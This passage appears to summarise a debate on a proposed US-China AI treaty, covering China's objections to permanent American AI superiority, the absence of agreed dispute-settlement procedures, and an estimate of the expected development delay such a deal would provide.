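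China may also refuse a deal that keeps it behind the United States in AI. Mowshowitz discusses one critic's view that China would accept equality but not a treaty that makes American superiority permanent, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. *Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that China leads in batteries, robots and electricity, and might not believe that a few months' lag in AI is dangerous. Mowshowitz replies that peace treaties often look impossible until both sides want one badly enough.

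The lack of agreed procedures makes a deal harder to accept. In *AI 2040*, the two presidents settle a dispute over a new training method by bargaining, threatening and yelling at each other. According to the critique, it is unclear why either country would give its rival the power to cripple its economy without first knowing how they would settle such disputes. The planner who replied said the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design.

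These obstacles affect the value of a delay before any deal is signed. After the attack on Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance that Plan A happens from 15% to 18%. If the deal would provide a delay of 6.5 years on average, an 18% chance of getting it gives an expected delay of about 1.2 years.
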